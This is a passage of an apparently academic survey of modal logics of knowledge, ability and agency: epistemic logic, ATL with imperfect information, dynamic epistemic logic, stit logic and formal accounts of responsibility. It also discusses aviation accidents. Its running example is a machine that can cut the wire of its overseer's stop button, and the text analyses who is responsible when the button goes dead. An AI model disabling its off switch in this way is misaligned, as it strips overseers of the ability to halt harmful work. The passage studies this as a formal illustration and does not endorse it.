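Together with propositional logic and the rule that agents know everything provable, these axioms make up the logic S5. Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge must be true. Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection for knowledge that comes from slightly inexact observation. Negative introspection is the most controversial of the four. Suppose an operator feels certain that the button works when it is dead. The operator doesn't know that the button works, because it doesn't, but also doesn't know that they lack this knowledge. S5 therefore suits agents who may be uncertain but are never mistaken,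 such as the human in the stop-button model.

Groups can know things in several ways. *Everybody knows* φ if each member does. φ is *distributed knowledge* if the members would know it after pooling their information, which means that φ is true in every state that no member can rule out. φ is *common knowledge* if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. In a model, this means that φ is true in every state we can reach by following the members' relations in chains of any length. In the stop-button model, the mode is common knowledge, but whether the task is harmful is only distributed knowledge, because the machine has that information and the human does not. David Lewis argued in 1969 that conventions depend on common knowledge. For example, traffic lights work because drivers know what red means, know that other drivers know it, and so on.

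### Agents who know too much

The first axiom and the rule about provable statements together imply that agents know every theorem of logic and everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this problem logical omniscience. An operator who had read the machine's program would know whether it will ever cut the button, even if working that out took centuries. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give an example from security. Many systems are safe only because attackers cannot factor a large number, but an attacker in a standard epistemic model who knows the number also knows its factors.

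Hintikka's early work allows us to read K as describing what is implicit in an agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. This is reasonable for a designer who wants to know whether a control panel displays enough information. It is less helpful for predicting what an operator will do with four seconds to think. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of describing more limited agents:

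- **The syntactic approach** simply lists the formulas that the agent knows in each state.
- **Awareness** adds a condition. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state the agent considers possible and the agent is also aware of φ.
- **Algorithmic knowledge** gives the agent a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when asked about φ. The agent knows φ if the answer is "yes".
- **Impossible worlds** are situations in which logic fails, for example because p and ¬p are both true. An agent who has not noticed the contradiction may treat such a world as possible, and then does not know the theorems that are false in it.

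Each approach can represent an agent who knows any finite list of formulas and nothing else. The drawback of this flexibility is that no general principle about knowledge holds. For example, an agent may know φ ∧ ψ without knowing φ.

The impossible-worlds and awareness approaches are equally expressive only if we allow agents who rule out every logically possible world. The difference shows up for an agent who treats at least one logically possible world as possible, even if what they "know" may be false. With impossible worlds, if this agent knows that they know ψ, they also know ψ. With awareness, they may not know ψ, because they can be aware of the sentence "I know ψ" without being aware of ψ itself.

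Halpern and Pucella conclude that which approach to use depends on the application. For agents with limited time, algorithmic knowledge seems the most useful, because the algorithm explains why an agent fails to know something. With awareness, the modeller has to decide by hand which formulas to leave out. The human at the stop button, however, could not identify the task even with unlimited time to think, because the human's information fits both tasks equally well.

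### Knowing that one can, and knowing how

Suppose the human's goal is for the machine to be off at the next step exactly if the task is harmful (off ↔ harmful). The action that achieves this goal depends on whether the task is harmful.

| | Task is harmful | Task is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| h presses | achieved | not achieved |
| h waits | not achieved | achieved |

The formula ⟪h⟫X(off ↔ harmful) is true in both live states, since each column of the table contains an action that works whatever the machine does. So K_h⟪h⟫X(off ↔ harmful) is also true, which means the human knows that there is a way to achieve the goal. But neither row works in both columns, so the human doesn't know which action to take.

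Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, describe a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. The traveller has a strategy for reaching prosperity and knows it, but does not know what the strategy is. To express the difference, they add an operator for knowing how. In the notation used here, H_iφ is true in a state if i has a single action that ensures φ at the next step from every state that i cannot tell from the current one. Knowing that one can and knowing how differ in the order of "every" and "some":

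- K_h⟪h⟫Xφ: for *every* state h considers possible, *some* action ensures φ there.
- H_hφ: *some* action ensures φ in *every* state h considers possible.

Philosophers call this the distinction between knowledge *de dicto* and *de re*. We can know that somebody murdered Dave without knowing who did. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) applies the distinction to a small game in which player A secretly chooses 0 or 1 and player B wins by choosing the other number. B always knows that a winning move exists but doesn't know which move it is.

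Naumov and Tao give a complete set of axioms for knowledge, ability and know-how. One axiom is that knowing how implies being able. Another is that agents who do not know how to achieve something know that they lack this knowledge, which again suits only agents who are never mistaken. An agent can have an ability without knowing it. If the human could not see the mode either, pressing the button would still stop a live machine, but the human would not know this, because the button might be dead.

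For coalitions, Naumov and Tao use distributed knowledge. By their definition, the human and the machine together know how to achieve off ↔ harmful, since the machine knows the task and the human has the button. This definition suits experts who meet and share what they know, but it overstates what an overseer and a machine know how to do together when the machine does not report its task.

### Strategies that an agent can follow

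For plans longer than one step, we need uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) gives the usual definition for agents without memory: a strategy σ is uniform if σ(s) = σ(t) whenever s ~_i t. For agents with perfect recall, who remember everything they have observed, a uniform strategy must prescribe the same action after any two sequences of states that have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step.

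Memory can make a large difference to what an agent can do. Suppose a lamp shows red during the first step if the task is harmful, and then goes out. A human with perfect recall can wait and still press at the right time. A human without memory has to act while the lamp is lit, because afterwards the two live states look the same again.

Knowing how to achieve a goal requires more than a uniform strategy that works. The strategy "press whenever the mode is live" is uniform, and it achieves the human's goal if the task happens to be harmful. If we require only that some uniform strategy succeed from the actual state, we count the human as able to achieve the goal even when success depends on luck. *Representing Strategies* (2016) objects that an agent may follow a uniform strategy that works without knowing that it works. The definition of H avoids this problem by requiring success from every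 state the agent considers possible.

The fixed-point algorithm for ATL also fails when strategies must be uniform. It looks for a good action in one state at a time, so it would find "press" in one live state and "wait" in the other and mark both as successes. A uniform strategy must choose the same action in all states the agent cannot distinguish. With perfect recall, it must choose the same action after all histories the agent cannot distinguish, and there are infinitely many histories.

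Model checking ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman had announced this based on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, but the first published proof appeared in Dima and Ţiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whether it eventually halts. For each Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct a finite model with three agents, in which agents 1 and 2 can keep a statement "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts.

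The construction works roughly as follows:

1. Agent 3's choices produce many possible histories. The histories of a given length, side by side, represent the tape at one moment. Some stand for cells of the tape, and others for separators between neighbouring cells.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell the history for a cell from the one for the separator to its right. Agent 2 cannot tell that separator from the next cell.
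3. Suppose the Turing machine should now move one cell to the right. At the current cell, only one action by agent 1 keeps "ok" true. Since agent 1's strategy is uniform, agent 1 must take the same action at the separator.
4. That action puts agent 2 in a position where only one reply keeps "ok" true. Agent 2 must then make the same reply at the next cell, and this moves the Turing machine's position there.
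5. If the Turing machine halts, no correct action is left, and "ok" becomes false.

No algorithm can determine, for every finite model of two overseers who see different things and remember everything, whether they can keep the system safe. Such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

The result depends on whether agents have memory and how information is divided among them. Agents without memory have only finitely many strategies in a finite model, so a computer can try them all. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that the problem is also decidable for some classes of models in which agents have memory. One such class has hierarchical observation, which means we can rank the agents so that each sees at least as much as the next. The stop-button model belongs to this class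 because the machine sees everything the human sees.

An agent may also lack information about other agents' plans. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) models this by specifying which agents know which other agents' strategies. An agent cannot distinguish two combinations of strategies that differ only in strategies it has no information about. For example, a human who knows that the machine's strategy is always to work also knows that waiting will leave the button live. In ATL, by contrast, the human must prepare for everything the machine could do.

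### Giving an agent the missing information

The human could achieve the goal if somebody reported the task. Dynamic epistemic logic describes how such events change what agents know. Its simplest form covers public announcements, which are always true and which everyone hears and believes. Modeling lies requires a logic of belief. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ is true after a truthful announcement of φ. To evaluate it, we delete every state where φ is false and check whether ψ is true in the current state, given the states that remain. If φ is false in the current state, nobody can truthfully announce it, and [φ!]ψ is vacuously true.

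Announcing that the task is harmful deletes three of the six states. The human can now tell all the remaining states apart and knows how to achieve the goal, namely by pressing. If the task is harmless, the opposite announcement tells the human to wait. The following two formulas are therefore true throughout the model:

- live → [harmful!]H_h(off ↔ harmful)
- live → [¬harmful!]H_h(off ↔ harmful)

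The report does not change the button or the machine. It adds an ability by removing a state in which pressing the button would have been a mistake. Deleting states is safe here because the task never changes. If a harmless task could become harmful later, deleting all the harmful states would also remove states that could still occur.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives axioms for removing announcements from a formula step by step, much as regression removes actions. For a basic statement p, [φ!]p is equivalent to φ → p. For knowledge, [φ!]K_iψ is equivalent to φ → K_i[φ!]ψ. So [harmful!]K_h harmful becomes harmful → K_h[harmful!]harmful, and then harmful → K_h(harmful → harmful), which is valid. Every formula without an operator for common knowledge has an equivalent without announcements.

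A basic statement becomes common knowledge once somebody announces it, but announcing some other statements makes them false. If we truthfully tell the human "the task is harmful and you don't know it", the human learns that the task is harmful, so the statement is no longer true.

Agents can learn as much from what others do as from what they say. In the muddy children puzzle, three children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and two of them have muddy foreheads. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy and asks any child who knows whether their own forehead is muddy to step forward. Nobody does. A child who was the only muddy one would have seen two clean foreheads and stepped forward, so all the children can now rule out the states with a single muddy child. When the father asks again, each muddy child sees only one other muddy forehead, concludes that their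 own must be muddy too, and steps forward. The third child can then infer that their own forehead is clean.

#### Events that only some agents observe

Not every report is public. Suppose an engineer telephones the human while the machine is live, and the machine registers the call but not what the engineer says. An event model describes the possible events, what must be true for each to occur, and which events each agent can tell apart. Here there are two possible events:

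- *report*: the engineer says that the task is harmful, which requires the task to be harmful;
- *small talk*: the engineer says nothing about the task, which can happen in any state.

The human can tell these events apart, but the machine cannot. The product update combines the original model with the event model to form a new model, whose states are the pairs (s, e) in which event e can occur in state s. An agent cannot tell (s, e) from (t, f) if it can tell neither s from t nor e from f. The update produces three pairs from the two live states.

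| State after the call | Other states h considers possible | Other states m considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| harmful, report | none | harmful, small talk |
| harmful, small talk | harmless, small talk | harmful, report |
| harmless, small talk | harmful, small talk | none |

In the first row, the human knows that the task is harmful and knows how to achieve the goal. The machine also knows that the task is harmful, but does not know that the human knows. Everybody therefore knows that the task is harmful, but this is not common knowledge, because the agents' relations lead from the first row to the second and then to the third, where the task is harmless. The difference could matter in practice if a program makes the machine cut the button once it knows that the human has found out. A human who hesitates for one step after a public announcement may then lose the button, whereas after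 the telephone call the machine would not yet cut it.

Event models can also include actions that change facts, so a plan can combine these with actions that change what agents know. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) studies games with both kinds of action and again requires uniform strategies. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one doctor can run a test, and another can interpret the result and prescribe the right medicine. Neither knows how to cure the patient alone, but the first knows how to get the second to know how.

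### Working out what a pilot did not know

A pilot's control inputs can also reveal what the pilot believes. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2017) uses this idea to analyse aviation accidents. Its Dynamic Agent Safety Logic (DASL) extends dynamic epistemic logic with a belief operator B_i and two action operators. In simplified notation, [i:a]φ means φ is true after agent i does a, and [i:a,S]φ means φ is true after i does a safely. Each action has an ordinary precondition, which must be true for the action to be possible, and a stricter safety precondition, written here as safe(a).

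The central axiom is that a pilot acts only if the pilot believes the action to be safe:

⟨i:a⟩φ → B_i⟨i:a,S⟩φ

DASL also assumes that beliefs are consistent, that knowledge implies belief, and that people who believe something believe that they know it. With these assumptions, DASL has to give up negative introspection, because otherwise belief and knowledge would be the same. Suppose a pilot believes φ, and so believes that they know φ. If the pilot did not know φ, then by negative introspection they would know that they didn't know it, and so believe that they didn't. The pilot's beliefs would then be inconsistent. So the pilot would have to know φ, and nobody could have a false belief.

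#### Air France 447

Air France 447 crashed in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the official investigation, ice probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed indicators disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched from a mode called Normal Law to Alternate Law 2, which has fewer protections against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach thinks the only explanation is that the pilot believed the aircraft was still in Normal Law.

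Ahrenbach encoded this moment in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The mode is Alternate Law 2, and the left and middle indicators show a very low airspeed. The flight data did not include the right-hand reading, so Ahrenbach assumed that it correctly showed cruising speed. The safety precondition for pulling the nose up hard is that the mode is Normal Law and the readings consistently show cruising speed. The proof is short, with a for the action and i for the pilot:

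1. ¬safe(a). The instruments contradict the safety precondition.
2. B_i safe(a). The pilot acted, so by the central axiom the pilot believed the action to be safe.
3. ¬K_i safe(a). This follows from 1, because nobody can know something false.
4. B_iK_i safe(a). This follows from 2, because people believe that they know what they believe.
5. ¬K_i¬K_i safe(a). Otherwise the pilot would also believe ¬K_i safe(a), which contradicts 4.

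So the pilot did not know that the action was safe, and was unaware of not knowing. The human at the stop button, by contrast, knows that the task is unknown and has a reason to ask. Ahrenbach proposes a safety requirement that would give pilots similar awareness. Whenever a safety precondition is false, the pilot should know that they do not know it to be true. A stronger requirement is that the pilot know that the precondition is false. In DASL, a pilot who knows this does not perform the action.

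Ahrenbach applies the same reasoning to the crashes of Copa Airlines flight 201 in 1992 and Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013. On the Copa flight, a faulty instrument showed the captain that the aircraft was banking left when it was not, and the captain rolled it 80 degrees to the right.

#### What the proof assumes

The conclusion depends mostly on the central axiom, that a pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe. Ahrenbach also proved in Coq that the conclusion holds for *every* unsafe action by any pilot, so the details of flight 447 matter only for establishing that the action was unsafe. The proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the central axiom is true of frightened pilots. DASL classifies a pilot as unaware of the danger even if he reacts by reflex, takes a known risk, or chooses the least dangerous option when none is safe.

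The formal version of the axiom has another problem. In Ahrenbach's semantics, ⟨i:a⟩⊤ is true whenever the ordinary precondition of a is true, so it means only that the pilot *could* do a. The axiom then implies that pilots believe every action open to them is safe, but any pilot in level flight could put the aircraft into a dive and knows that this is unsafe. To get the intended meaning, we would have to include the pilot's decision in the precondition, but in the Coq version the precondition is only a configuration of the instruments.

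The choice of facts in the safety precondition also affects what the proof implies about the pilot. The assumed right-hand reading is harmless, because the mode alone makes the precondition false. But the precondition combines statements about the mode and the airspeed readings, and agents in DASL are logically omniscient, so a pilot who believes the whole combination also believes each part. The proof therefore implies that the pilot believed both that the aircraft was in Normal Law and that the readings consistently showed cruising speed. The model does not fit a pilot who noticed the conflicting readings but missed the change of mode. If Ahrenbach had put only the mode into the precondition, the same proof would have left open what the pilot believed about airspeed.

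This matters for the runtime monitor that Ahrenbach has in mind. After an unsafe input, the monitor would infer which readings the pilot had missed and dim less important displays until the pilot corrected the input. Dimming might help if the pilot had missed the mode, but if the pilot knew about the danger and was comparing several bad options, it could hide information that the pilot was using.

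*A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) starts from agents' information rather than their actions. It gives each person and machine a local state and derives what they know from that state. This avoids assuming that people act only when they feel safe, but the modeller then has to decide whether a pilot has taken in a reading on the display, and so whether the reading belongs in the pilot's local state.

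## What agents see to: stit logic

Coalition logic and epistemic logic describe what the human at the stop button can do and knows, but not what the human does. The formula ⟪h⟫X off is true in mode live whether the human then presses or waits. If the machine cuts while the human waits, neither logic can express who made the button dead. Stit logic can, because the truth of its formulas depends on the choices agents actually make.

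"Stit" is short for "sees to it that". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. Belnap also proposes a test for whether a sentence ascribes an action to an agent, which is whether the sentence is equivalent to "the agent sees to it that" followed by the same sentence. "The human presses the button" passes the test, and "the human gets older" fails it.

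### Histories and choices

Stit logic models time as a tree of moments. Each moment has one past and usually several possible futures, and a history is a complete path through the tree. We evaluate a formula at a moment and on a history through it, because what an agent is doing now can differ from one history to another.

An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. The agent picks one of these sets rather than a single history. At a live moment, the machine's choice to cut contains every history that begins with cut+wait or cut+press. This choice leaves open what the human does now and what either agent does later.

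For this to work, the tree has to record joint choices as well as states. If it recorded only states, the sequence live, off, off, … would belong to two of the machine's choices at once, because it can begin with work+press or cut+press. We therefore give each live moment four branches, one for each joint choice, and two of them lead to off.

Stit logic also assumes that agents choose independently. Any combination of choices, one per agent, must have at least one history in common, so no agent's choice can remove an option that another agent has at the same moment. The stop-button model meets this condition because all four joint choices are possible. To represent a fast cut defeating a simultaneous press, a modeller has to let the human press without effect instead of deleting the option to press.

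### Seeing to it, with and without an alternative

Write Sett φ ("φ is settled") if φ is true on every history through the present moment, and Poss φ if φ is true on at least one. There are two common ways to define "agent i sees to it that φ":

- [i stit]φ is true if φ is true on every history in i's present choice. Logicians call this operator the Chellas stit.
- [i dstit]φ is true if [i stit]φ is true and φ is not settled. This is the deliberative stit, which Belnap credits to Franz von Kutschera and John Horty.

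For a coalition C, [C stit]φ is true if φ is true on every history that belongs to the present choices of all C's members. The empty coalition rules out no histories, so [∅ stit]φ means the same as Sett φ.

Under the Chellas operator, every agent sees to it that φ whenever φ is inevitable. For example, every agent sees to it that two and two make four. In mode dead, the human sees to it that the button stays dead, because it stays dead whatever the human does. The deliberative operator excludes both cases by requiring that φ could have been false.

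The definitions also differ on refraining. The Chellas operator obeys the same four principles as the knowledge operator K_i, including the counterpart of negative introspection, ¬[i stit]φ → [i stit]¬[i stit]φ. So if an agent does not see to it that φ, the agent sees to it that they do not see to it that φ. Belnap objects that you did not see to it that the sickle moon hung high last night, but you did not see to your "failure" to do so either.

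With the deliberative operator, [i dstit]¬[i dstit]φ is true exactly when i does not see to it that φ but has another choice that would. This is a reasonable definition of refraining. A human who waits in mode live refrains from stopping the machine, but one who waits in mode dead does not, because no available choice would stop it.

In return, the deliberative operator loses the law that an agent who sees to something also sees to all its consequences. In Belnap's example, someone who bandages an injured man sees to it that an injured man is bandaged, but not that there is an injured man, even though the first implies the second. Likewise, a human who presses a live button may see to it that a machine with a harmful task stops, without seeing to it that the task is harmful.

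Belnap also asks whether an agent who sees to something could have done otherwise. Under the deliberative operator, an agent i who sees to it that φ could have done otherwise in the sense of refraining, because φ is false on some history and the choice i makes on that history does not guarantee φ. But i may have had no choice that guaranteed ¬φ, and definitions of responsibility differ on whether such a choice is required.

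Belnap's own operator, the achievement stit, concerns past choices instead. It holds now if an earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the present fact, and the fact was not already inevitable before that choice.

### Who made the button dead?

Take a live moment and a history that begins with cut+wait, so that the next mode is dead.

| Who | Next modes that the choice leaves open | What they see to |
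|---|---|---|
| m, by cutting | dead, off | X ¬live |
| h, by waiting | live, dead | X ¬off |
| m and h together | dead | X dead |

The machine sees to it that the next mode is not live, and the human sees to it that the mode is not off. Only the two together see to it that the mode is dead. All three statements are also true with the deliberative operator, since each result was avoidable.

The machine alone does not see to it that the button is dead, because cutting would not have led to a dead button if the human had pressed. This may seem too lenient, since the machine cut the button while the human only stood there. If cut+press led to dead instead, both outcomes in the machine's row would be dead, and the machine alone would see to it. The verdict thus depends on what a press would have done, even though the human never pressed, so an investigator would have to find out how fast the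 machine can cut the button.

### Two definitions of responsibility

Much recent work starts from the principle that a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed and criticised this principle in 1969. AI researchers usually interpret "could have done otherwise" as having had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They call this counterfactual responsibility. By this definition, both the machine and the human are responsible for the dead button, because the machine could have worked and the human could have pressed.

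In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe a case with the same structure. Two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, both are responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion of responsibility. Each factory may then excuse itself by blaming the other.

Their clemency example has the opposite structure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose they decide simultaneously and both refuse. Each of them sees to it that the execution goes ahead, but neither could have prevented it alone. So nobody is counterfactually responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap.

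| | Button goes dead (cut+wait) | Execution (both refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Who alone sees to it? | nobody | board and governor |
| Who alone could have prevented it? | machine and human | nobody |

In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) proposes a version of seeing-to-it responsibility for agents who act in sequence, and proves that neither this notion nor counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of the other. For some outcomes, nobody is responsible in either sense.

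Neither definition distinguishes sabotage from inattention, a difference that depends on what the agents knew and wanted. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) builds a stit logic around three categories from earlier work by Jan Broersen. An agent who brings about a state of affairs is causally responsible for it. The agent is also informationally responsible if they did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if they did so both knowingly and intentionally. Whether the agent is blamed or praised depends on what they ought to have done.

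#### Responsibility and ignorance

An agent may have had a winning choice without being able to identify it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use the example of drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks one. Bob could have picked the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him for not doing so. Their definition of responsibility therefore also requires that the agent knew the strategy. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a similar definition, on which a coalition must have had the power to avoid the event and been aware of it. The same work distinguishes this strategic notion from a causal one, which corresponds to "but-for" causes, without which the event would not have happened.

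In the stop button example, whether the human is responsible depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose that the task is harmful, the machine works and the human waits. The human is responsible for the fact that a machine with a harmful task is still running, because the human knew that pressing the button would certainly prevent this. But the human is not responsible for failing to match the action to the task, because the human could not tell which of the two actions would match.

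#### Closing a gap by choosing an order

When agents act in turn and see the earlier choices, a later agent can often prevent an outcome that nobody could have prevented if they had all chosen at once. In another example from Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition, where a woman and a man from each team must wear costumes of the same colour. They turn up in three different colours and the judges disqualify them. If they chose independently, nobody is responsible. If Ann chose first, Bob and Charles are both responsible, because each could have matched her. If Ann chose last, only she is responsible.

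The clemency gap remains whether the governor or the board acts first. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival either. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, therefore consider responsibility for the gap itself. If the board had supported the petition, the governor would have been responsible for any execution. A board that refuses is therefore second-order responsible, meaning that it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the execution.

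If n agents act once each in a fixed order, somebody is always responsible at order n or below, but the responsibility can be rather remote. Suppose three factories act in turn and any one of them can kill the fish by polluting. If the first pollutes, it is only third-order responsible. In stit logic, we can say more directly that the first factory saw to it that the fish died.

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a design for gaps is Π₃-complete when a short formula describes the design. This makes the problem as hard as deciding statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …" about true-or-false variables. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, with one fewer alternation between "for every" and "there is". Checking that a design has neither gaps nor diffusion is also Π₂-complete, so it is easier in this sense than checking for gaps alone. For gaps of order d,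 the problem is Π₂ₔ₊₁-complete.

#### Dictators and overseers

Naumov and Tao also examine the rule for launching American Minuteman missiles. After the president gives the order, two officers must turn their keys simultaneously, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. If the missiles launch, the president and both officers are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If an officer doesn't turn a key, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

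Naumov and Tao prove that, with full information, a procedure with two possible outcomes has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, every course of events includes a point at which some agent can ensure either outcome. For example, a dean who may decide a question or pass it to a committee is responsible even for the committee's decision.

This standard requires somebody to be responsible for every outcome, including the good ones. The missile rule fails because nobody can launch alone, which is the purpose of the rule. The stop button also fails, because nobody is responsible when the button survives. A designer who only wants somebody to be responsible for harm has many more options.

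A similar theorem holds for diffusion, where more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Suppose that Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both Congress and the president could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, show that if agents act in turn with full information, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion for every outcome. With two agents, one must be a dictator from the start.

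In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat the same overlap as a safeguard. A procedure has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory can dump its waste in either of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories connected to it dump there. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can protect every lake by sending one load to each, because the other can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives all four. If fish die, both agents are responsible.

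Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever some division of the decisions among agents gives k-oversight, a division among just k agents does too. Their algorithm finds one in polynomial time, given a graph that lists all the decision points. (The harder problems above start from a formula, which can be exponentially shorter than such a graph.)

Having a second agent who can prevent harm is useful beforehand, even if it makes blame harder to assign afterwards. But k-oversight guarantees only that the agents have this power. For example, the machine and the human can each keep the button from going dead, but it still goes dead if the machine cuts and the human waits.

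#### Shares of responsibility

When outcomes depend on chance, often no agent can guarantee any of them. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two cars approaching an icy junction. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2; if the second brakes, it fails with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. Suppose neither brakes and they crash. Neither car could have ruled out a crash by braking, so neither is responsible under the strict counterfactual definition.

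Mu and Najib instead ask how likely the crash would be if some of the cars kept to their actual choices and the others did their best to avoid it:

- Neither car keeps to its choice: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- Only the first car does: 0.6.
- Only the second car does: 0.2.
- Both do: 1.

They then divide responsibility by the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds across all the orders in which the agents could join. The first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it joins first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its share is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The first car's share is larger because its braking would have been more likely to work.

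For cut+wait, the same calculation assigns half the responsibility to the machine and half to the human, since either could have reduced the probability of a dead button to zero. The method measures influence on the outcome and ignores motives. Mu and Najib do not present it as a definitive account of responsibility. They also add these shares to a logic of probabilistic ability, for which model checking needs only polynomial memory.

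### From doing to being able

Stit logic can also express the abilities that coalition logic describes. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *From Coalition Logic to STIT*, translate

⟪C⟫Xφ as Poss [C stit]Xφ

Poss [C stit]Xφ means that it is possible now that C sees to it that φ is true next. On a history where the human waits instead of pressing a working button, [h stit]X off is false, but Poss [h stit]X off is true because the human could have pressed it.

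A formula of coalition logic is satisfiable if and only if its translation is satisfiable in stit logic with discrete time and the requirement that the choices of all the agents together determine the next moment. If chance also affects the outcome, the modeller can add an agent called "nature".

The translation splits ability into "some choice" (Poss) and "every outcome" ([C stit]). Unlike ability, [C stit] on its own satisfies the law for operators of the "every" kind.

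The position of X matters. Poss X[C stit]φ would mean only that some history leads to a moment at which C sees to it that φ. In mode live, Poss X[m stit]dead is true because the button may go dead, and any agent then trivially sees to it that the button is dead. Poss X[h stit]off is true for a similar reason. By superadditivity, the two agents together should then be able to reach a moment that is both dead and off, which is impossible.

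Leaving X out of the translation does not work either. An agent i with a single match can produce a flame at the next step, but will then be unable to produce one at the step after. Coalition logic expresses this as ⟪i⟫X(flame ∧ ¬⟪i⟫X flame). Without X, the translation would require i to see to it that there is a flame while being unable to do so, which is a contradiction.

### Agents and their means

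The PDL formula [cut+wait]dead specifies how the button goes dead, but PDL does not name the agent. Stit logic names the agent and leaves out the action. The formula [{m,h} stit]X dead specifies who brings this about, and would be equally true if the machine had overwritten the button's software instead of cutting a wire. An engineer who wants to prevent a recurrence also needs to know the method, which the stit formula omits.

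Combined systems label each transition with an event, as PDL does, and add a relation for each agent that links events that the agent's choice does not decide between. In the stop-button model, the machine's relation links cut+wait with cut+press, and the human's links cut+wait with work+wait. These relations also specify who makes the choice, which PDL's operator ∪ does not.

The relations have the same form as those for knowledge. At the moment of choosing, the machine can know that it is cutting but not whether the human is pressing, so it can know about the outcome exactly what its choice guarantees. This resemblance has made it possible to add agents' control over events to dynamic epistemic logic. The resemblance is only formal, though, since a blindfolded human who presses a live button sees to it that the machine stops without knowing it.

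### The cost of group agency

For individual agents and without temporal operators, stit logic has a short complete list of axioms. They are the S5 principles for Sett and for each [i stit], the axiom Sett φ → [i stit]φ, and an axiom for independence. With two agents, the last of these is

Poss [m stit]φ ∧ Poss [h stit]ψ → Poss ([m stit]φ ∧ [h stit]ψ)

If the machine can see to one thing and the human to another, both can happen at once. It also follows that [m stit][h stit]φ is equivalent to Sett φ, so the machine cannot determine what the human chooses at the same moment.

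*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) proves that satisfiability in this logic is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that adding operators for coalitions makes satisfiability undecidable when there are three or more agents, even without temporal operators. The resulting logic also has no finite list of axiom schemes from which all its valid formulas follow by the standard rules.

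Their proof uses a geometrical picture:

1. With three agents, each combination of choices is a point in a three-dimensional grid, with one direction for each agent. By independence, no point is missing.
2. Let agents 2 and 3 keep their choices while agent 1's varies. The outcomes then lie on a line in direction 1, so [{2,3} stit]φ means that φ is true along that line.
3. An older logic, S5³, has one operator for each direction of such a grid, and its satisfiability problem is undecidable.
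4. Every formula of S5³ has a translation into group stit that is satisfiable exactly if the original is. An algorithm for group stit would therefore also decide S5³.

The theorem concerns satisfiability across all models, so evaluating a group stit formula about the next step in the stop-button model still requires checking only four outcomes.

Several restrictions avoid the problem. Coalition logic, which combines Poss, [C stit] and X into one operator, is PSPACE-complete. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that satisfiability is only NP-complete if the coalitions in the language form a chain, such as ∅, {1}, {1,2}. Some satisfiable formulas of group stit have only infinite models, but *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) sets a fixed limit on the number of actions each agent has and translates the resulting version into a logic where every satisfiable formula has a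 finite model. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) presents a decidable logic with both time and duties, so these do not by themselves cause undecidability.

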